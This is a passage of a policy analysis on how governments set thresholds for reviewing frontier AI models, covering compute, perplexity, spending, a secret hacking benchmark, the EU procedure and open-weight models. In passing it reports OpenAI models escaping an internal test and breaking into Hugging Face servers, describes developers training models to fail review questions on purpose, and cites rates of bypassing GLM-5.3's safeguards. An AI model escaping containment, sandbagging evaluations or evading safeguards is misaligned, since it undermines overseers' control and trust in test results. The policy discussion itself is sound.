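Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a capability trigger gives developers a reason to run fewer tests and disclose less, because discovering a dangerous ability would bring them under regulation. The public depends on large developers for much of what it knows about these risks, so this could leave everyone worse informed. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many worrying properties, such as a tendency to deceive, are too poorly understood to put in a legal definition. That objection is weaker for a hacking benchmark, since a tester can usually see whether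 an attack worked. Ball and Ramakrishnan would still consider a trigger for clearly demonstrated, highly dangerous abilities if lawmakers wrote it cautiously.

A benchmark score also depends on how much time and computing power the tester allows. The same model might fall below a capability threshold with an hour to work and above it with a day. The threshold therefore has to specify the test conditions as well as the score, or two honest testers could reach different conclusions about the same model.

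### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a text of T tokens, let pᵢ be the probability it gave to the token that actually came at position i. Then:

loss = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

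perplexity = e^loss

If the model gives the correct token a probability of one in eight every time, the loss is ln 8, or about 2.08, and the perplexity is 8. The model does as well as someone guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity falls as predictions improve, so if the probability rises to one in six, the perplexity drops to 6.

Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. He proposed this as a way to slow development, but a review could also set a perplexity threshold and cover every model below it.

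Perplexity has an advantage over training compute because it reflects better methods. If a developer finds a way to get the same predictions from half the computation, the model's FLOP count falls but its perplexity doesn't change. For this reason, Tenobrus of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, thought perplexity was "directionally much better than just compute", while doubting that it was exactly the right metric (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Perplexity is also available earlier than most capability results, because developers measure it during pretraining.

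*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties with limiting perplexity that Pachocki himself named. Results are hard to compare between companies, partly because each may use different test texts and divide words into tokens differently. A perplexity score has no direct connection to a specific danger, such as the model being able to break into a bank. It also doesn't measure progress made outside pretraining. Nobody knows how low perplexity can go, since some of what people write is impossible to predict.

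Larsen and colleagues add that developers could game a perplexity limit. They say a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. This model would predict ordinary English badly, so its perplexity would make it seem less capable than it is. They still think such a limit would do some good, though less than other proposals for slowing AI development.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised loss as a research tool and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but described three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

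His first objection is that loss misses the effect of reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. It also reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A review based on loss could therefore have covered GPT-4.5 and left out o3, the more capable model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at roughly equal loss, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

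Kaplan's second objection, like that of Larsen and colleagues, is that developers could game the measure. A developer could easily change its training methods so that the loss looked worse without making the model weaker. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

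The third objection is weaker if perplexity only decides which models officials review. A company would have little reason to redesign its training to avoid a short test, though it might do so to avoid a delay of several months. The first objection is just as serious for a review as for a limit. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but Pachocki had already acknowledged the same weakness.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first two require tests of the model, so they have the same difficulties as a capability threshold. Perplexity may be more useful as an early warning. Kaplan notes that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and officials could first test models with unusually low perplexity.

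### Revenue, spending and the case for regulating developers

California's SB 53 uses both compute and company size. Its heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliated companies. Smaller developers above the compute threshold have lighter duties, such as reporting a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also uses a $500 million revenue threshold.

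The figure is a political compromise. An early version of SB 53 set it at $100 million, and lawmakers raised it to answer the bill's opponents, according to a committee analysis by the California Assembly (2025). Being above or below the threshold still makes only a modest difference. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. None of these requirements makes a developer wait for official approval before a launch.

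Revenue is an odd measure of danger, because a start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model before it sells anything. Spending is closer to the activity that creates the risk. Anthropic's white paper of June 2026 proposed basing coverage on a combination of financial measures, which Thomas calls "compound financial triggers at the firm level". Such a rule covers more companies and is harder to escape if a company has to meet only one of the conditions rather than all of them.

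Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, make the fullest case for this approach. Their sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. The rules would apply to a covered developer's conduct as a whole, including how it trains, tests and guards its models.

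Ball and Ramakrishnan think a widely used AI system is more like a bank's products than like a drug, because its safety depends on continuous monitoring and on the company's other systems. Regulators can examine each drug separately because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They supervise a bank as an institution because a problem inside it can make its products risky overnight.

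Some risks don't come from any single model and would be hard to address with a rule about individual models. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also own a very capable agent with no knowledge of dangerous biology and a much weaker model that has that knowledge, and the two could be dangerous together even if each passed its own test.

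Regulating the developer also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Companies constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to new tools. A rule that counted every small change as a new model would be unworkable, but a looser one might miss an important change. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that developers report at regular intervals and whenever they make a decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk, whatever they call the result.

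One objection to a spending threshold is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries to keep each one below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in areas such as banking and labour law. Only a few companies can plausibly claim to be at the frontier, so such attempts would be fairly obvious.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have more trouble with the objection that the rule would cover too little. If dangerous abilities become cheap to develop, a company that spends far less than $1 billion could produce a model that helps people make biological weapons. They admit that they don't have a very good answer, but argue that the largest developers would still need their own rules and that society should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. The California Legislature makes a similar admission in *California SB 53*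 (2025), which says that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require further legislation. California may now be moving in that direction, since a plan announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends baseline standards for all AI companies.

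People also disagree about whether to leave out start-ups. Ball and Ramakrishnan see their exclusion as an advantage of a high spending threshold, because it spares small companies the cost of compliance and reserves scarce government expertise for the largest developers. Thomas wants start-ups that develop new models to join his self-regulatory body, because members help write the rules. He thinks the cost of taking part would be trivial next to the cost of frontier-scale computing. The disagreement arises partly because companies covered by Thomas's plan would get a vote as well as obligations.

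Officials can use a spending threshold to decide which companies to watch, but they would still need a capability test or something like it to choose which models to review before release. A large developer may release many models and updates in a year, and officials can't spend 30 days on each. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan's reporting rule depends on someone judging that a decision will bring a substantial gain in capability.

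### Four hypothetical models under each rule

The following models are imaginary, but their sizes are realistic enough to show how the rules differ:

- **Flagship:** A company that spends $15 billion a year on AI research trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 46 trillion tokens, using 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It is very good at hacking.
- **Small distilled model:** The same company trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, many of them written by the flagship. This takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the result is nearly as good at hacking.
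- **Fine-tuned derivative:** A security firm with $200 million in revenue and a $50 million AI budget licenses another developer's model, which took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It spends another 5 × 10²³ FLOP making the model an expert hacker.
- **Start-up's first large model:** A company with $20 million in revenue and a $600 million research budget trains a 300-billion-parameter model on 60 trillion tokens, using 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It predicts text as well as the flagship but is poor at hacking.

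For the perplexity rule, suppose that officials set the threshold just above the flagship's score, and that the small model and the model the derivative was built from both predict text less well than the flagship does.

| Rule | Flagship | Small distilled model | Fine-tuned derivative | Start-up's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: 10²⁵ FLOP | Covered | Not covered | Original model only | Covered |
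| SB 53, lighter duties: 10²⁶ FLOP | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| SB 53, full duties: 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million revenue | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Thomas: developer has any model at 10²⁶ FLOP | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| June 2026 order: hacking benchmark | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Perplexity line | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
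| Ball and Ramakrishnan: $1 billion research spending | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The European entry for the derivative reflects the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines. Under these guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and the security firm used 1%.

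The hacking benchmark gives the best results in this example, covering the three models that are good at hacking and leaving out the start-up's model. But that is partly because the example states how well each model hacks. Real officials would have to test all four to find out. They could save some effort by testing only models above 10²⁶ FLOP or from companies that spend over $1 billion. They would then test the flagship, the distilled model and the start-up's model, and only the first two would be covered.

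It would still miss the derivative, which comes from a small company and took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, even including the original model's training. Lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁵ would at least cover the original model before its release, and testers could themselves try fine-tuning it for hacking. But CAISI and its partners would have many more models to examine.

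## Who sets the threshold, and who can contest it

The director of the NSA decides which models the US review covers. The European Commission has a similar power under the EU's AI Act, and the California Legislature wrote its threshold into state law. Some reformers would give the job to an industry-funded standards body, and others to a civilian agency. Only some of these arrangements let a developer read the rule and dispute the result.

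### Five possible decision-makers

Under the June 2026 order, the NSA director sets the threshold and decides which models reach it, and the order requires no review from outside the government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no independent expert able to catch errors. Officials must "maintain" the benchmark, but the order sets no schedule for revising it. A developer that disputes its score can ask the same officials to look again, but they do not have to respond.

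In California, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to recommend changes, which take effect only if the Legislature passes them. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. If the state sues a developer, the developer can argue in court that it falls outside the definition.

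Demis Hassabis has proposed a standards body that would set the benchmarks itself, under federal supervision. Thomas proposes that an industry body advise on the threshold and a government supervisor decide it. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge so that its work "can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

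| Arrangement | Who proposes | Who decides | Is the rule public? | How does it change? | Can a developer object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order | Treasury, NSA and CISA, which develop the benchmark | NSA director | No | Officials revise it, with no set schedule | No formal right |
| EU AI Act | The developer, by notifying, or a scientific panel, by sending an alert | European Commission | Yes | The Commission amends it, unless Parliament or the member states object | Yes, to the Commission and in court |
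| California's SB 53 | Department of Technology | Legislature | Yes | The Legislature passes a new law | In court, if the state sues |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body | The body, under federal supervision | Possibly in part | The body revises its benchmarks | Not specified |
| Thomas's supervisor | Industry body, as adviser | Supervisor | Yes | The supervisor updates it | Probably, in federal court |

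The NSA director could change the threshold in a day, while the California Legislature might need a year. Quick changes help when a new training method makes the old threshold useless. But they are harder on a developer that has already spent months training a model under the old threshold, especially if nobody tells it about the change.

### The European procedure, step by step

The EU has the most detailed procedure. The European Commission's official text of *Article 52*, which includes amendments up to July 2026, sets out most of the steps for identifying a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk".

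The developer is the first to assess whether its model crosses the threshold. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a law firm's summary, explains that the developer calculates its training compute using methods in the Commission's guidelines. If the total exceeds 10²⁵ operations, the Act's presumption of systemic risk applies and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks.

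The two weeks start when the model crosses the threshold, or when the developer knows that it will, if that is earlier. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a copy of the Act's own explanation, points out that developers allocate computing power long before they use it. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would know from its training plan that the model would cross the threshold, and might have to notify the Commission before the run began.

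The developer can then try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. The start-up's model in the earlier comparison, which was large but poor at hacking, could plausibly qualify, but its developer would still have to address other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. If the Commission finds that the developer has not sufficiently substantiated its arguments, it rejects them and the classification stands.

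The timing makes a rebuttal difficult. Under Article 52, the developer presents its arguments with the notification, which may be due before the model is finished. The developer would then have to argue from its plans and similar models, without test results from the model itself.

The Commission can also designate a model without a notification. It can do so if the developer should have reported the model but didn't, or if a model below the compute threshold has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of models above it. An annex lists the criteria, which include the model's size, its benchmark results and how many businesses use it. The Commission could use this power to cover the small distilled model that the 10²⁵ threshold misses.

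Under Article 90 of the *EU AI Act*, a scientific panel of independent experts may send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or meets the conditions for classification. The panel must give its reasons. The Commission then informs a board of member states and may use its powers to request documents or evaluate the model. The panel can't designate a model itself, but it gives outside experts a formal way to point out one that the developer and officials have both missed, and the US order has no similar provision.

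If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative or after an alert, the developer can request a reassessment after six months. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months to ask again. Each request must give new reasons that have arisen since the decision, so a developer whose only objection is that the original decision was wrong would have to ask the EU's courts to annul it.

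A successor may have replaced the model by the end of those six months. The delay is tolerable mainly because classification adds duties but doesn't hold back a release. If coverage meant a 30-day wait before release, an appeal would have to be decided within days to be useful.

The Commission must also publish a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Article 52 sets no deadline for the list.

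Publishing a draft has already led the European Commission to change one of its figures. In April 2025 it consulted on guidelines that would generally have treated a model as "general-purpose" above 10²² operations. The final version, *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), raised this to 10²³, because the smaller models in the draft's examples came from academic and non-profit groups that the Commission did not consider representative. This threshold is lower than the one for systemic risk and carries lighter duties, but the Commission found the problem before the rule took effect, partly because it had to show its examples. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

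The duty to notify has applied since August 2, 2025. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers, including fines, a year later, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Enforcement began only four months ago, so there has been little time for a contested case to show how well the procedure works.

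### The case for a secret threshold and the case against

President Trump's order requires officials to keep the hacking benchmark secret but gives no reason. One likely reason is that good hacking tests can contain working attack methods or flaws that nobody has fixed yet. A foreign intelligence service might also learn from the threshold what the NSA considers dangerous and how well it can measure that danger.

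If developers knew the questions, they could also train their models to the test. A company that wants to avoid review has a reason to score badly, whereas the usual worry with benchmarks is that companies will inflate their scores. Such a company could teach its model to fail the questions while leaving its general hacking ability intact. Published questions could also end up in training data by accident and make a mediocre model look dangerous.

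Both arguments for secrecy are strong for the test questions and weaker for the threshold. If the government announced that the review covers any model able to break into a well-defended company network without human help, developers would know roughly whether their models were covered, and attackers would gain very little. Neither argument justifies hiding the procedure, such as who makes the decision and how long they have.

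The non-profit group Protect Democracy has made the fullest argument against secrecy. On September 1, it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director and three other agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and courts can't review decisions they can't identify. Companies in the review don't know what officials expect of them, and those left out don't know why. The public can't tell whether an official favoured a company for good reasons or bad ones. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) bases part of this concern on the administration's record, including what he describes as retaliation against AI companies that restricted the use of their technology.

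The complaint also argues that secrecy makes testing worse. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page report and two independent groups published their own analysis. Other developers could learn from these publications but couldn't find out whether the government's review checks for the same kind of failure.

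Outsiders may also have less government research to draw on. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the June order. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, responded to such news reports on June 30 by asking the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible, according to the Office of Senator Budd (2026). Outsiders could compare the NSA's decisions with CAISI's published reports, though those reports wouldn't reveal the NSA's threshold.

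### What the government has disclosed

Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text, the legal authority behind it and the identities of the trusted partners, but not for the benchmark or the threshold. It believed that none of the material it requested was classified, as a White House official had suggested in August when he declined to "broadcast" unclassified material.

On October 30 the government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that officials had to provide, which lists 30 records with 60 pages in total:

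- The framework itself, dated July 31, is seven pages long.
- A draft executive order from May, also seven pages, is the record that officials cited for the legal authority.
- The other 28 records, with 46 pages, are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release.

The government withheld the framework partly under a national security exemption, and its letter warned of "grave damage" from disclosure. That exemption applies only to properly classified information, so either officials classified some or all of the framework after August, or the official's remark that month was misleading. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. In early November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's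 reasons.

The index also gives some evidence about who chooses the partners. Officials said they withheld the 28 messages because the partners' names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. If companies send in lists and officials reply with the names they have cleared, the government does more than receive information. This fits Axios' account of the GPT-5.6 launch, in which officials approved each customer, better than it fits OpenAI's milder statement that it had "shared" the names.

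### Smaller labs and the senators' letter

Smaller developers complain that their largest competitors know the rules and they don't. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on the draft, and the White House told Axios that it was talking to "many more" companies. Forlini reported that several smaller ones attended the August 4 briefing. But a source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework.

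Customers may come to prefer models that the government has reviewed, which worries small labs even if the review never delays them. Nolan found that some companies working with open-weight models didn't know whether they could submit one. Others saw an advantage in facing fewer obstacles while they catch up. Fewer small labs could also take part if they know too little about the review. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported an industry concern that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer.

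The complaint has support well beyond the small labs. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy group, organised a letter to the president, signed by groups including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Center for American Progress. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warns that sharing a framework only with the largest companies may entrench their models, but accepts that officials may need to withhold parts of the framework.

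Five Democratic senators, including Adam Schiff and Mark Warner, focused on what happens to a company that disagrees with the government. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), dated August 3, asks whether a developer would get notice, a chance to present technical evidence, a deadline for the decision and an appeal. It also asks how officials distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a flaw that a developer can fix, and an ability that is too dangerous to release. The dispute over Fable 5 in June centred on this distinction.

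The senators argue that unpredictable rules push customers towards Chinese models. Their evidence for this is weak. They note that the share price of a Chinese lab under US trade restrictions roughly doubled after Anthropic withdrew its models, but many things could have caused the rise. They also note that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in because the safeguards on American models got in the way. That example is mainly about safeguards, though the senators suspect that American labs make them too strict because they can't tell what officials want.

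The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The White House doesn't appear to have published an answer. The White House official made the remark about unclassified material on the day of the letter, and the refusal in the lawsuit followed in October. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators were still asking about the industry's influence on the framework in early October.

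### When an industry body sets its own boundary

An industry body that publishes its threshold could still have a conflict of interest. Thomas points out that the boundary of his proposed body determines who pays compliance costs and who votes on the rules, so established members would want to draw it to their own advantage.

Large members could burden small competitors, at almost no cost to themselves, by setting the threshold too low. If the required tests cost $5 million a year, they would take up 0.03% of a $15 billion research budget but 10% of a $50 million one. Members might also set the threshold so that it covers their flagship models but misses the cheaper ones they sell in greater numbers. They could defend either choice with a technical argument, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether they believed it.

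Thomas proposes that the government supervisor set and update the threshold, with the industry body only advising. The supervisor could also designate individual companies that had structured themselves to escape the rules.

This takes the threshold out of the members' control but exposes it to political control. Thomas expects any supervising agency to follow the president's wishes, because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. He relies on the industry body's board for independence, but the supervisor would set the threshold. A president could punish a company through a designation. Thomas's proposed safeguards for the supervisor's rulemaking, including stated reasons and court review, would therefore matter most when the supervisor changed the threshold or singled out a company.

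Some groups would object even if the supervisor set the threshold. In a September 16 letter to the Senate, ARI and other organisations asked Congress to have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. Thomas's supervisor would decide which companies the rules cover, but the industry body would still write most of the rules.

### A public rule with secret test questions

Most of the critics would accept some secrecy. ARI's coalition and the senators both allow for it, and Protect Democracy left the benchmark and threshold out of its request. As a compromise, the government could publish the procedure and a plain description of the abilities that trigger a review, but keep the test questions secret. The description would also have to include the test conditions.

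Developers would still have to trust that the secret questions matched the public description. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and cybersecurity staff, and because of restrictions on outside work, they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a hospital or a small software company could see whether it qualified.

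An extra assessor would take time and money, though the federation considers this manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts. Those contracts also limit their independence. The centres don't need to please OpenAI or Anthropic, but many depend on the Department of War, which includes the NSA. They could credibly tell a developer that its model had exceeded the threshold, but a developer contesting a designation would need them to tell the NSA that its test was wrong, which they might find harder.

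## Open-weight, foreign and internally used models

A dispute over the threshold matters only for models that officials get to see. The White House's August framework reportedly excludes open-weight models. It is also voluntary, and Chinese companies have little reason to cooperate. Developers who do take part would submit a model shortly before launch, when their staff may have been using it for months.

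### Why the framework leaves out open-weight models

The White House has not publicly explained the exclusion. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, noted that open models did not yet match the best American systems. They wrote that the administration was trying to contain security risks without regulating so heavily that the country loses the AI race to China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested another motive in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. He said officials seem to fear an oligopoly of closed AI companies more than Chinese competition.

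The gap in ability is a poor reason to exempt open models. If they are too weak to be dangerous, a capability threshold leaves them out anyway. The exemption matters only once an open model crosses the threshold, which is when a review would be most useful. But open models that are exempt at first could face review later if their abilities jump, according to 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state media report that cites The Wall Street Journal.

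Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* raises the more basic objection that making a model downloadable doesn't remove its risk. Someone attacking a bank cares what the model can do, regardless of its licence.

Nolan reported a worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" models, and the exemption adds to that worry for open developers. A cautious hospital or bank might prefer a model that officials had examined, even though customers wouldn't learn much from the approval without knowing which tests officials ran or what counted as a pass. Letting open developers volunteer for the same tests would remove most of this disadvantage.

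### A release that nobody can undo

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in June and bring it back with a new classifier, but a developer cannot do this once it has published a model's weights. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that people with the weights can often reverse that training easily. A joint report by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House's committee on China put the cost of removing the safeguards from one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars in computing.

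If officials miss a problem in a closed model, they may still be able to address it after release, but testing an open-weight model can change the outcome only if it happens before the developer releases the weights.

The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, accepted part of this reasoning. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when the company announced GLM-5.3 in August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

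In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in that result. But better safeguards would have done little to stop a determined attacker. In its report on the previous model, GLM-5.2, CAISI pointed out that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust. A review of an open model should therefore focus on what the model can do without its safeguards.

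Open weights also benefit users, who can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a particular task, and rely on it without fearing that the provider will change or withdraw it. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days.

### How far open models trail closed ones

UK AISI estimated in July that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. Its internal tests had put the gap at six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025.

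The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws and breaking encryption. UK AISI gave each model five attempts per task, then looked for the closed model with the most similar success rate. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. The higher figure comes from simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of these, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

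UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also have no active defenders. Its testers did not try to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The open models were also cheaper to use. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

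The estimate came with a warning that open developers might not repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 seems to have repeated at least part of it. Fasano and colleagues found that it could build complete attacks without human help, the ability that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. If Z.ai kept to its two-week delay, the weights came out about 20 weeks after the Mythos announcement. CAISI independently judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking, though that doesn't mean it matches Mythos. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, a record for an open model but behind the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

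The few months by which open models lag help only if defenders use the time to fix flaws. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview before similar models became public, and an open model is less dangerous if the flaws it can find have already been fixed. This is a better argument for treating open models leniently than the fact that they are weaker. But it depends on how quickly hospitals and utilities install the fixes, and a shorter lag gives them less time.

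### Why a voluntary review doesn't reach Chinese developers

American companies join the review partly to stay on good terms with their government. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, don't have that incentive, and to join they would have to submit unreleased models to a review that involves the NSA. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for their models.

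Officials don't need a developer's permission to test a model that anyone can download, but such tests happen after the weights have been released. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and CAISI finished assessing it 22 days later.

Testers had a better opportunity with Moonshot's Kimi K3, because the company launched the model on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23 the two governments' institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 browser flaws, it never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so on about 20. The assessment gave defenders useful warning, but neither institute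 could have stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights if the results had been alarming.

Axios reported that in 2025 the US government weighed an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The government also considered using the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations subject to trade restrictions. Z.ai is already on that list, but Americans can still download its models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after developers publish weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

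Reviewing American models may have a small indirect effect on Chinese ones. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, of distilling American models on a huge scale. These companies can't easily distil a model that isn't yet on sale, so delaying an American launch by a month may also delay the models that imitate it, though American customers would have to wait the extra month too.

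### Thomas's plan for certifying foreign models

Thomas would regulate the American businesses that supply foreign models. The law would bar cloud hosts, resellers and other companies from offering a closed foreign model unless his proposed self-regulatory body had certified the version used in the United States. Foreign developers would have to meet the body's rules but could not vote on them. Thomas thinks Congress would never let a Chinese company help write American rules or test Mythos's hacking ability.

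Open models would have to meet the same standard, but their developers have no incentive to pay for testing. Thomas suggests that the government supervisor test these models at public expense and keep a registry of those that pass. If a model failed, a company could propose a fix and pay for a retest. Businesses could deploy only registered models, and would have to attest, under penalty, that they had not fine-tuned the models to weaken safeguards or add dangerous abilities.

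This would work best against large cloud companies, because a service that sells access to Kimi K3 is easy to find and has assets and customers to lose. Thomas concedes that blocking won't stop a determined user, but argues that business use accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk.

Inspectors would have more trouble with businesses that run models on their own servers. The House Committee on Homeland Security found that companies can adapt a Chinese model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Its joint investigation with the House Select Committee on China began in April with Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The Select Committee's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) accused both of building products on Chinese models. The committees spent seven months on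 document requests and briefings, and an inspector would have to do something similar for thousands of companies. A registry could record a digital fingerprint of each approved file, but even harmless fine-tuning changes the fingerprint. Inspectors would then have to rely on the company's account of what it had changed.

The plan would do little to stop criminals. The House report cites public accounts of an attacker who breached several large South Korean banks in September and October using a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. An American registry wouldn't have prevented that, because the attacker didn't need an American company to supply the model. A registry could protect people from badly secured models in the products they use, which is a worthwhile but narrower aim.

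It would also make law-abiding companies wait. If testing took as long as CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, attackers could use a new model for three weeks before American security teams could lawfully deploy it. The supervisor could reduce this disadvantage by allowing defensive use during testing.

In the long run, Thomas favours Google's idea that each country should test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. The United States and Britain could plausibly do this, since their institutes already test models together. An agreement with China is much harder to imagine. American agencies say that Chinese companies' distillation probably happened with their government's knowledge, so Washington would be relying on tests from a government it accuses of tolerating theft. Even friendly countries would need to know what standard they were accepting, and the US threshold is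 secret.

### Models used inside the company

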